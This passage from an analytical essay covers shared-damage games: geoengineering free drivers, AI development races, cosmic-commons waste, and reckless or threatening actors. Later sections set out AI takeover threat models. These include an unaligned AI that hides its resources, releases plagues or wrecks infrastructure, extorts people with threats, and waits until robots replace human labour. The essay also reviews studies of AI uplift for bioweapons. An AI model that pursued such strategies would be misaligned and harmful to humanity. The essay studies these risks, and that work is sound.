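| 1 | 10.60 (10.7%) | 9.80 (9.9%) | 98.8 |
| 5 | 9.84 (10.4%) | 9.04 (9.6%) | 94.4 |
| 9 | 9.14 (10.1%) | 8.34 (9.2%) | 90.6 |
| 10 | 8.97 (10%) | – | 89.7 |

A group gains by acting no matter how many others already have. When only one group has not acted, it has 8.34 units and would have 8.97 if it acted too. But if every group acts, each keeps its original share and has about a tenth fewer units than if none had acted.

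Actions that benefit one party but damage everyone are a problem for the strategy-stealing argument, in which a majority protects itself by copying its rivals. In Christiano's numbers, an AI holds 1 unit of resources and humans hold 99. Suppose an action gives whoever takes it 0.05 units but destroys 2% of everyone's resources. If the AI acts alone, the human share falls from 99% to 98.95%. If the humans split into 99 groups and each copies the AI, as in the proof of Taylor's theorem, they regain their 99% share. But a hundred losses of 2% leave only 13% of the original resources, and everyone's gains bring the total to only about 18 units. The humans therefore lose about four fifths of their resources to regain 0.05 percentage points of share.

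The humans would do better to ignore a single such action, but they cannot ignore them indefinitely. If the AI acts a hundred times and nobody responds, it ends with 2.3 units and the humans with 13.1, so the human share falls to 85%. The majority needs a way to stop the action or make it unprofitable. Charging the AI for acting could make it unprofitable, but this requires someone who can collect the money. In the example with ten groups, a fine of slightly more than 0.6 units would be enough. The textbook remedy is to charge the actor for the damage it does to everyone else, here 1.8 units, so that it acts only when the total grows.

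*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry* (Castaño-Yepes, Herrera and Parra-Domínguez, 2026) models a contest in which two players pick the same resource. Competition destroys part of the resource's value, and the players divide the rest. A better bargainer can get more of what is left, but no division restores the lost value.

### Cooling the planet with sulphur

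Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, above the weather. The gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect light until they fall out of the stratosphere after a year or two. Weitzman notes in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) that blocking about 1% of incoming sunlight would be enough.

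Spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere cools the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tons of the gas there, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years. However, spraying does not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans keep becoming more acidic and someone has to keep spraying.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, cite engineering estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early spraying programme and $10–20 billion a year at full scale. They put the cost of cutting emissions at around $1 trillion a year. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each country prefers to let others act. This free-rider problem leads to too little action. Weitzman argued that spraying creates the opposite problem because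 it is so cheap. A country in danger from heat or flooding could pay for the whole programme itself, and everyone else would have to live with the climate it chose. He called such a country a "free driver".

A free driver does too much because others can add to the cooling but cannot easily undo it. Suppose ten countries want cooling of 0.1°C, 0.2°C and so on up to 1°C. The country that wants 1°C sprays until it reaches that level, which is too much for the other nine.

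Weitzman proposes a vote in which any increase in cooling needs a supermajority, whose size depends on how much worse it is to overshoot than to undershoot. Suppose that a tenth of a degree too much hurts a country three times as much as a tenth too little. Going from 0.2°C to 0.3°C brings eight countries closer to what they want and takes two further away. Each of the two loses three times what each of the eight gains, so the total benefit is 8 and the total harm is 6. Going on to 0.4°C would help seven countries and hurt three, for a benefit of 7 and a harm of 9. The best level is therefore 0.3°C, and requiring 75% of the votes for every increase would stop the cooling there. Nobody has to be paid to comply, which makes the rule simpler than a treaty on emissions. But Weitzman presents it as an exploratory idea, and a government whose people are dying of heat might ignore the vote.

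### Who could act alone

Weitzman wrote that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade "if unopposed", which is a big assumption. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) objects that his game leaves out sanctions and counter-geoengineering, in which one state deliberately warms the planet to cancel another's cooling, for instance by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas. If both sides could change the temperature cheaply, they might spend money cancelling each other's efforts, or they might foresee this and agree on a temperature.

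Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, asked which states could cool the planet by 1°C by 2050 without help. A state would need a hundred or more aircraft that can carry heavy loads at very high altitude, and no such aircraft exists yet. Only ten states have the aerospace industry to build them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. The aircraft would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics on both sides of the equator. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition. Bangladesh, one of Weitzman's examples of a country that might be desperate enough to act, is not one of the ten.

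Secrecy would not help a weaker state much. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) argue that other countries could reliably detect a spraying programme well before it was large enough to affect them. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of global temperatures.

Hartzmark and Shue are less reassuring. They think sanctions might not deter a government facing millions of deaths, and that a believable threat to spray could push other countries into a joint programme. Horton and colleagues have the better case on a fast, large programme, because they considered aircraft and airbases as well as money. But they chose 1°C by 2050 as an extreme scenario, and more states could manage something smaller or slower.

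In the shared-damage model, small groups have the most reason to act, but here they are also the least able to. The two countries that could act over everyone's objections would bear a much larger share of any worldwide damage. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would bear about a quarter of any evenly spread damage.

Countries might also act in groups. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz, 2013) describes a game, based on climate simulations, in which regions want different amounts of cooling and only a powerful enough coalition can deploy it. In this game, members prefer the smallest coalition that is powerful enough. According to a press release reprinted by Solar Daily, each new member would want to change the amount of cooling, and spraying is so cheap that the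 member's financial contribution would not make up for that. Outsiders would want to join and members would want to keep them out, whereas in emissions negotiations the difficulty is getting countries to take part.

If several groups sprayed separately, the result could be worse than a single programme or no programme at all. The Debrief describes simulations by Columbia University researchers that compared one coordinated programme with a "wild west" of countries and companies acting independently. The researchers concluded that success depends as much on governance as on physics.

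### Who would gain and who would lose

In the model so far, the action harms everyone else, but people disagree about whether solar geoengineering does. If cooling benefits most countries, d is negative for them, and a free driver helps them until it cools the planet too much.

Climate models consistently show that spraying would lower the average temperature within months, but their results for particular places differ much more. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the cooling would be uneven and would inevitably change rainfall, and that for some regions the models differ on whether rain would increase or decrease. Rainfall also depends on where the aircraft spray. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in 2013 that three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010 followed large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere.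 In their simulations, spraying only in the north caused drought in the Sahel, while spraying only in the south brought it more rain. A northern state that cooled only its own hemisphere could therefore ruin harvests in Niger.

Programmes that spread the particles evenly do much better in simulations. In 2019, Peter Irvine and colleagues simulated a world with twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide and enough dimming to offset half of the warming. The dimming worsened changes in average temperatures, extreme temperatures, water availability or extreme rainfall on less than 1% of ice-free land. But they dimmed the sun in the model instead of adding particles, so the result shows what an almost ideal programme might achieve.

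The benefits of solar geoengineering would probably go mostly to hot countries, many of them poor. In 2020, Anthony Harding and colleagues estimated its effect on incomes with a method like the one Diffenbaugh and Burke had used for past warming. The effect on average world income varied greatly with the statistical model, but geoengineering reduced inequality between countries in every version. In 2024, Harding and others estimated that cooling a much warmer world by 1°C would prevent about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year, mostly in hot, poor regions.

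David Keith, a co-author of both the 2019 and the 2024 papers, has long argued for more research into the technology, and critics could fairly ask for confirmation from people who have not. But the finding about inequality is plausible, because if heat holds back hot countries, cooling should help them. Those countries also have the strongest motive to spray. Countries such as Canada or Russia, which may gain from some warming, would lose share and might lose resources too.

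### What happens if the spraying stops

The greatest danger comes from stopping. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming that the particles have hidden for decades would return within a few years of the last flight. This is termination shock. Hartzmark and Shue call the hidden warming "ecological debt" and use a simple formula for the temperature that would prevail without geoengineering:

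warming = 2.3 × log₂(S/280),

where S is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm) and 280 is its pre-industrial level. At 427 ppm this gives 1.4°C, roughly today's warming, and at 800 ppm it gives about 3.5°C. If spraying had held warming at 1.5°C while carbon dioxide rose to 800 ppm, the debt would be about 2°C.

IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a war or financial collapse stops the flights and neither ecosystems nor farmers have time to adapt. Christopher Trisos and colleagues warned in 2018 that many species could not move fast enough to follow the climate they need.

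In the same year, Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that termination shock would be easier to avoid than most people assumed. Temperatures would not rise much for months, and in that time any of several countries could restart the programme, especially if they kept spare aircraft. Governments would have a strong reason to do so, because the shock would hurt them too. The argument is convincing for a strike, a coup or a bombed airfield. It is weaker for a catastrophe that disables all the capable countries at once, which Seth Baum and colleagues had called a "double catastrophe" in 2013. A pandemic or a nuclear war could stop the flights when the survivors were least able to cope with rapid warming.

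Hartzmark and Shue tried to weigh the risk of termination against the benefits of geoengineering. In their baseline, the programme has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, or about 22% over fifty years, and nobody can restart it. Termination permanently reduces productivity by up to 12.5% at 800 ppm of carbon dioxide, on top of the harm from the heat. Still, welfare is higher with geoengineering than without it, partly because decades of milder temperatures come before much masked warming builds up. The result can reverse if the annual risk is very high and stopping already does substantial damage at moderate carbon dioxide levels.

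Hartzmark and Shue stress that many of their inputs are poorly known. Their measure covers the whole world, so a higher total does not mean that every country gains. In the baseline, the prospect of geoengineering alone raises the present value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5%, because it makes strict carbon taxes less likely. That prospect also weakens the incentive to invent cheap ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, which would be the only way to clear the debt.

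### Companies, funders and bans

A few companies already hope to profit from solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" online. Two former Israeli government physicists and a colleague founded the more ambitious Stardust Solutions in 2023. Josh Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that Stardust announced a $60 million investment in October 2025, the largest ever in this field. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million in total and wants governments as customers. Its founders argue that governments may need the technology within a decade and that someone should test it properly before then.

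IO+ reported in March 2026 that Stardust planned outdoor experiments as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, who studies geoengineering at Cornell University, thinks that the company is moving much too fast and that a for-profit business should not develop a global thermostat. A company that sells cooling by the year would also profit if it were unsafe for the world to stop the cooling.

Public and charitable funding is growing too. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme worth about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments. It has also helped to fund work on the politics, such as Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s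 Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for research on such intervention.

Opponents have had some success. Protests ended an experiment over Sweden in 2021 and another in California in 2024. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many American state legislatures considered bans or strict limits between 2024 and 2026, and Tennessee and Florida passed bans. An advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council and Germany's environment agency have both recommended prohibitions. But there is no binding global ban. The UN's biodiversity convention discourages large-scale use but leaves room for small experiments, and Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly adopted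 neither of two proposed resolutions.

### Racing to build AI

Developers of AI may face a similar choice if caution slows them down. A developer that skips safety tests is more likely to finish first, but if its system causes a catastrophe, everyone suffers. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1−e, where e measures how hostile the teams are.

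Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3, both know it, and e is 1, so each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose perfect safety, its rival could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. To the rival, a 70% chance of success is much better than certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.3, because the rival would then have to give up safety entirely to win. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster, even though both teams would have been happy to build a safe AI.

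If e is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The rival could overtake the leader by choosing 0.3, but it expects just as much from letting the leader win, since half of 0.6 is also 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40%, and it falls to zero if e is 0.3 or less. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

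The model assumes that safety always costs speed and that a team can win by being reckless. It leaves out commercial reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing customers over an unreliable product. Reducing hostility between developers may still help. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A developer that kept such a promise would have a low e, meaning little hostility toward its rivals.

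### Burning the cosmic commons

A race could waste resources on a much larger scale if people or their descendants settle other stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumed that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system, because the leading ships travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and the first to arrive takes it. After a long time, the colonists at the frontier will be the descendants of whoever moved fastest.

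A colony might wait until it had grown enough to launch 1,000 ships, of which ten would survive. A rival that left sooner with 100 ships, of which one survived, would still replace itself and would get ahead. As long as colonies at the frontier average more than one surviving ship, some of them can gain by leaving earlier or flying faster. Hanson therefore concluded that at the very edge, only one of the ships a colony launches survives on average. The rest of what the colony produced goes into ships that never arrive.

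Wei Dai uses Hanson's argument to deny that space settlement is a unit-sum game. In his simplest example, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a fraction of the second galaxy equal to its fraction of their combined spending, which is the Tullock contest with γ equal to 1. In equilibrium, each player spends half of what it owns, or a quarter of a galaxy. Each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had 1 if they had split the second galaxy peacefully. With ten players, the same formula implies that together they spend 90% of the first galaxy, and each ends with 0.11 of a galaxy instead of 0.2. The players' shares are equal in every case, but the waste grows with the number of competitors.

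Some people who have debated this with Wei Dai doubt that extra spending would achieve much, because probes might get close to the speed of light, the maximum possible, using a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and saves about 9,000 years on a journey of a million light-years. That saving is small for the energy used, but a colonist who arrives 9,000 years before a rival still gets the star. Wei Dai adds that players could spend their resources on more ships or on warships instead of speed.

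How much they would burn also depends on how far each ship flies. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so many generations compete and selection has time to work. Probes launched directly at distant galaxies would go through few generations, and launching them would use limited resources. Hanson's own model also allows for large regions of unused resources behind the frontier. When Wei Dai asked him in 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to work out a model. Nobody can say with confidence whether a race would waste 1% of the reachable universe or most of it.

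### Whether the parties could negotiate

In all these races, the competitors could gain from an agreement. The ten groups at the start of this section would each be better off if they all agreed not to act, and so would the ten players competing for a galaxy. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome in space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

States have made such agreements before. One case Horton and colleagues examined is atmospheric nuclear testing, which gave the tester useful data and spread fallout around the world. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. This fits the prediction that smaller powers have less reason to hold back, but France and China had also started later and had more to learn from each test. The agreement greatly reduced fallout even though France and China refused to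 join.

Agreements in space would be harder to enforce, because people on Earth could do little to make a ship that left a thousand years ago comply with a treaty. But the parties might agree on rules before anyone leaves and build them into the ships.

Wei Dai replies that even easy negotiation would not make the game unit-sum, because only some parties can credibly threaten to ruin everything. In his two-player example, A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and ruin for both at 0. B also values winning at 3, but values a win for A at 0, the same as ruin. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same options, and if B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

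B would press the button, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and an even chance of winning is worth only 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A, which is the 40% chance of winning 3 that remains after B presses. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B then gets everything without either side taking a risk or anything being lost.

Negotiation can therefore prevent the waste and still change each side's share of influence. A has the same button as B but can't use it as effectively, because A would prefer defeat to ruin. Wei Dai's opponents reply that few actors are likely to have values like B's, so most negotiations would go better than this one. A state that wants its people to survive, or a company that wants customers, would lose a great deal from ruin no matter who won.

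## Actors with little to lose from a general catastrophe

An actor who causes a general catastrophe and gains nothing from it usually loses share as well as resources. Suppose C holds 20 of the world's 100 units and spends 2 of them to start a plague, which then destroys half of everyone's remaining units, including C's. C ends with 9 of 49 units, or 18.4%, down from 20%. The severity of the plague doesn't affect this figure, because evenly spread damage doesn't change shares.

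The damage from a plague should deter an actor from releasing it only if the plague would hit that actor as hard as everyone else and the actor minds the loss. An AI system cannot catch a disease, so it might lose less. Some people may not care what happens to the world, and a few have wanted it to end.

Lower exposure matters most when a catastrophe destroys nearly everything. The table shows what happens to an actor that starts with 1 unit out of 100 and loses a tenth of it, while everyone else loses a larger proportion.

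| Everyone else's loss | Total afterwards | Actor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.4 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10.8 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 1.9 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 90% |

In the last row, the actor has 0.9 units, less than it started with, but everyone else combined has only about a ninth as much.

### Damage that people suffer and software does not

Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. It could threaten to release an engineered plague or to wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. An AI serving people could not protect them by making the same threat, because the plague would not hurt its rival.

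Christiano thinks the underlying problem is that an aligned AI's goal refers to particular people. An AI that does what Anna wants needs her to live long enough to work out what that is, whereas a paperclip maximiser's whole goal is in its software. He suggests that, as a last resort, people could go into some kind of storage and come back when it was safe. He expects that most people would hate this, and that it will almost certainly never be necessary.

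Other participants in the debate think this asymmetry weakens the strategy-stealing assumption more than Christiano allows. One argued in a forum comment that unaligned AIs could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people and the AIs that serve them, and that these could do little similar harm in return. Another pointed out that you can't copy the strategy of a rival whose first attack kills you. The reply was that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, and people could have attacked first. But to do that, they would have had to know they had an enemy, and an AI with 1% of the world's resources would have good reason to hide.

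Whether a plague counts as a targeted attack depends on how one divides the world into groups. Among human groups it is indiscriminate, and their shares change only to the extent that their loss rates differ. If the groups are people and AI systems, all the direct damage falls on people, so t, the fraction of the damage that falls only on the chosen victim, is close to 1. Suppose an AI has 1 unit of resources and people have 99. By the condition for imperfectly aimed attacks, the AI could use up nine tenths of its own resources to destroy 90 of people's units and still gain a little share.

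An AI system might end up richer after a general catastrophe. Survivors of the Black Death took over the land and buildings of the dead, and AI systems could similarly take over power stations and data centres if they could run them.

Some people might also expect to be safe. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. Such a country could gain a larger share of influence if a pandemic killed most people elsewhere, but it would soon run short of the fuel, medicines and spare parts it used to import.

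### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems depend on others' work even more than an island does. Christiano mentions in an aside that the asymmetry might favour humans, because machines rely on complex infrastructure. At present, the asymmetry clearly does favour humans. Data centres need electricity around the clock, and many keep only enough diesel to run for a few days without the grid. Their hardware also breaks down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

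Replacing the AI's chips is harder still. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, each with more than 100,000 parts. If a plague killed most of the people who do this work, the AI would soon lose nearly everything too. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all resources. If people lose 90% of theirs and the AI, without power or spare parts, loses 99% of its own, its share falls to about 0.1%.

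An AI that wanted to outlast people would therefore have to wait until machines could do these jobs, or keep enough people alive to do them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that takes over robots, uses them to spread biological weapons and then gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it could take its time because it can plan over periods far longer than a human life. But to keep its chips running, it would have to restart the production of parts before its existing ones wore out, using robots that the paper calls rudimentary.

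Two other works from 2025 suggest how long the dependence might last. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an unaligned AI spends several years building a robot economy with human help and kills people in 2030, when it no longer needs them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AIs to begin by directing human workers, whom robots would later replace. They think robot factories that build more robot factories might at first double their output about once a year. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in about ten years.

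Neither work is strong evidence about dates, because the first is a story written to be plausible and the second extrapolates from factories that still employ people. An AI might also manage with a much smaller industrial base than today's, since it would not need to feed or house anyone. Still, both works suggest that the dependence would last for years after AI became able to plan an attack, because mines and chip factories take time to build.

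People may find this advantage harder to use over time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies and armies to hand over so much to AI that switching it off would endanger the economy and national defence. A government could still cut the power to a data centre, but doing so would also hurt its own citizens if hospitals and food deliveries depended on that data centre.

### Recklessness and threats

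An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI wants to survive. Christiano lists recklessness as a separate way strategy-stealing can fail. An actor who does not mind if the world ends can gain by taking risks that more cautious actors would not copy.

Suppose an AI has 1 unit, people have 99, and the AI can double its holdings by taking a gamble that has a 10% chance of destroying the world. If it gambles five times while people keep their 99 units, the world has a 59% chance of surviving, in which case the AI ends up with 32 units, or 24% of the total. People cannot safely protect their share by copying the AI. If they split into 99 groups and each group took its own gamble, the world would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of surviving a single round.

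Christiano thinks recklessness is a fairly minor problem because he believes extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident. Fewer people try to kill everyone than take careless risks, but he does not think they are rare enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong even about the present.

Some actors have little to lose from a general catastrophe. This is a reason to worry more about deliberate destruction, but it has little bearing on how likely an accident is. The argument is weaker for technologies such as mirror life, which could escape from a laboratory whose staff meant no harm. It also doesn't address the share of influence that a reckless actor gains if it is lucky enough to avoid a catastrophe.

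An actor may be able to gain influence just by threatening destruction. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents value X and 1% value Y. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority cannot make the same threat. If the majority thinks the minority would carry out the threat with probability q, it can expect 0.99 × (1−q) of the world from refusing and 0.5 from giving in. Refusing is better if q is below about 49%. The majority might also refuse a more credible threat, because giving in would encourage other minorities to make threats. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is but can imagine it being a big deal.

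Some actors might reject every bargain. In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith describes "locust-like" agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. People and a paperclip maximiser could agree not to waste a galaxy, because both want to use it for something. Locust-like agents want to burn it, so an offer to leave more for everyone would not appeal to them. Carlsmith uses them as an illustration and leaves open whether such values are realistic.

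### People who have wanted a catastrophe

Such motives are rare among humans. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the training and money to make a biological weapon.

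By the early 1990s, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and members with degrees in medicine, chemistry and biology. It tried several times to spread biological agents, once using a harmless vaccine strain, but killed nobody with them. In March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,000 injured.

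They use Aum's case to argue that a similar group with AI could do far more harm. They also say Aum had limited expertise, which is true of its biology but less so of its chemistry. A 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, found that the group had made many basic mistakes and had found biological weapons harder to produce and spread than chemical ones.

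Aum cared about its own survival. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would live through it and build a new society. Even the subway attack had a narrower purpose than general catastrophe. The group expected a police raid and chose lines that met beneath Tokyo's government district.

In 1971, two students in Chicago founded a group called R.I.S.E., which planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with its own members. Like Aum, the students expected to lose less from the catastrophe than other people would. Recruits told the authorities, and prosecutors charged the pair in January 1972.

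The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 seems to have wanted people not to exist. He had posted that nobody should be born without consenting to it. The bomb killed him and injured four others, and the clinic said its stored embryos were safe.

These cases show that the motive exists but not how common it is, since someone with the same wish and no plan might never have been noticed. Everyone in these cases lacked the means to do what they wanted.

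### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A person's power to destroy can be far greater than their share of the world's resources. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. His job put him at the controls, so he did not need to own the aircraft or have much money.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology gave that kind of power to a great many people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

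Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems or stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. People's motives also vary so widely that some, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than ten years.

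He describes four ways in which a technology could bring this about.

| Bostrom's name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Easy nukes (type 1) | A weapon is so easy to make that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it |
| Safe first strike (type 2a) | Powerful actors can devastate the world and have an incentive to do so, for example by attacking before a rival does |
| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Many actors each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harms add up to devastation |
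| Surprising strangelets (type 0) | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set off the disaster without meaning to |

The ten groups in the shared-damage example face a mild version of Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario. Only his "easy nukes" scenario requires people who want the catastrophe. That name comes from a thought experiment in which anyone could release nuclear energy with household materials. Physicists in the early 1930s could not have known that a bomb would instead require rare materials and a huge industrial effort.

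The danger depends on how many people have both the motive and the means to destroy civilisation. Suppose one person in ten million would do it if they could. That is 820 people in a world of 8.2 billion. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number with both is about 0.08, so there is probably nobody. If a new tool gives the skill to one person in ten, the expected number rises to 82 without any change in motives.

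The calculation probably exaggerates the overlap, because people who spend years in training usually have careers and families to lose. A tool that replaced the training would also remove this protection. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in an essay that Transformer quotes. He worries that powerful AI could give malicious people of average ability a way to kill millions, and that one of them would eventually use it.

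Bostrom does not claim to have shown that there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. New technology can also help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine development, so the world does not necessarily become more vulnerable when attacks become easier.

### How much AI helps with biology

AI developers have looked hardest for this kind of danger in biology. The best public experiment tested large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represented the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models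 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, cautions in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result.

Other measures favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted all participants. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence against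 a very large effect of the models available in mid-2025, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio, a non-profit, and the RAND Corporation later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Missing hands-on skills were therefore not the only obstacle. This makes the result less reassuring about later models, because wrong answers should become rarer as models improve, even though practical skill may be slow to acquire with any chatbot.

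Models do much better on written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of this kind, experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI scored 28%, about half of the 55% to 61% that recent models scored working alone.

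*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who worked entirely on computers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares this study with other experiments and reports its main result, that accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI. The comparison also includes two 2024 studies that found no significant benefit from AI. The difference between these results and those from the laboratory suggests that AI has helped more with knowledge and planning than with physical work.

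In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why help with planning may not be enough. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Making one step certain only doubles the chance, to 1.6%. However, small improvements at every step compound. If AI raised each step's chance from 50% to 70%, the attack would succeed about 8% of the time, about ten times the original rate.

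Developers judge their newer models to be more dangerous than the trial's results would suggest. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model had passed the CB-1 threshold, so it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which an AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions and reported that several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2 remained.

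Reflection, another AI company, reached a more reassuring conclusion about its own model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote hypothetical plans with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, another developer's model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, citing the small sample and one outlier among the participants. But a small sample with an outlier cannot establish that there was no effect, so it is a reason to withhold judgement. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

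Anthropic and Reflection were evaluating their own products, and companies may also set cautious thresholds to avoid missing a danger. No laboratory trial as large as the 2025 one seems to have tested the 2026 models. Those models could therefore help a novice more or less than the companies' evaluations suggest.

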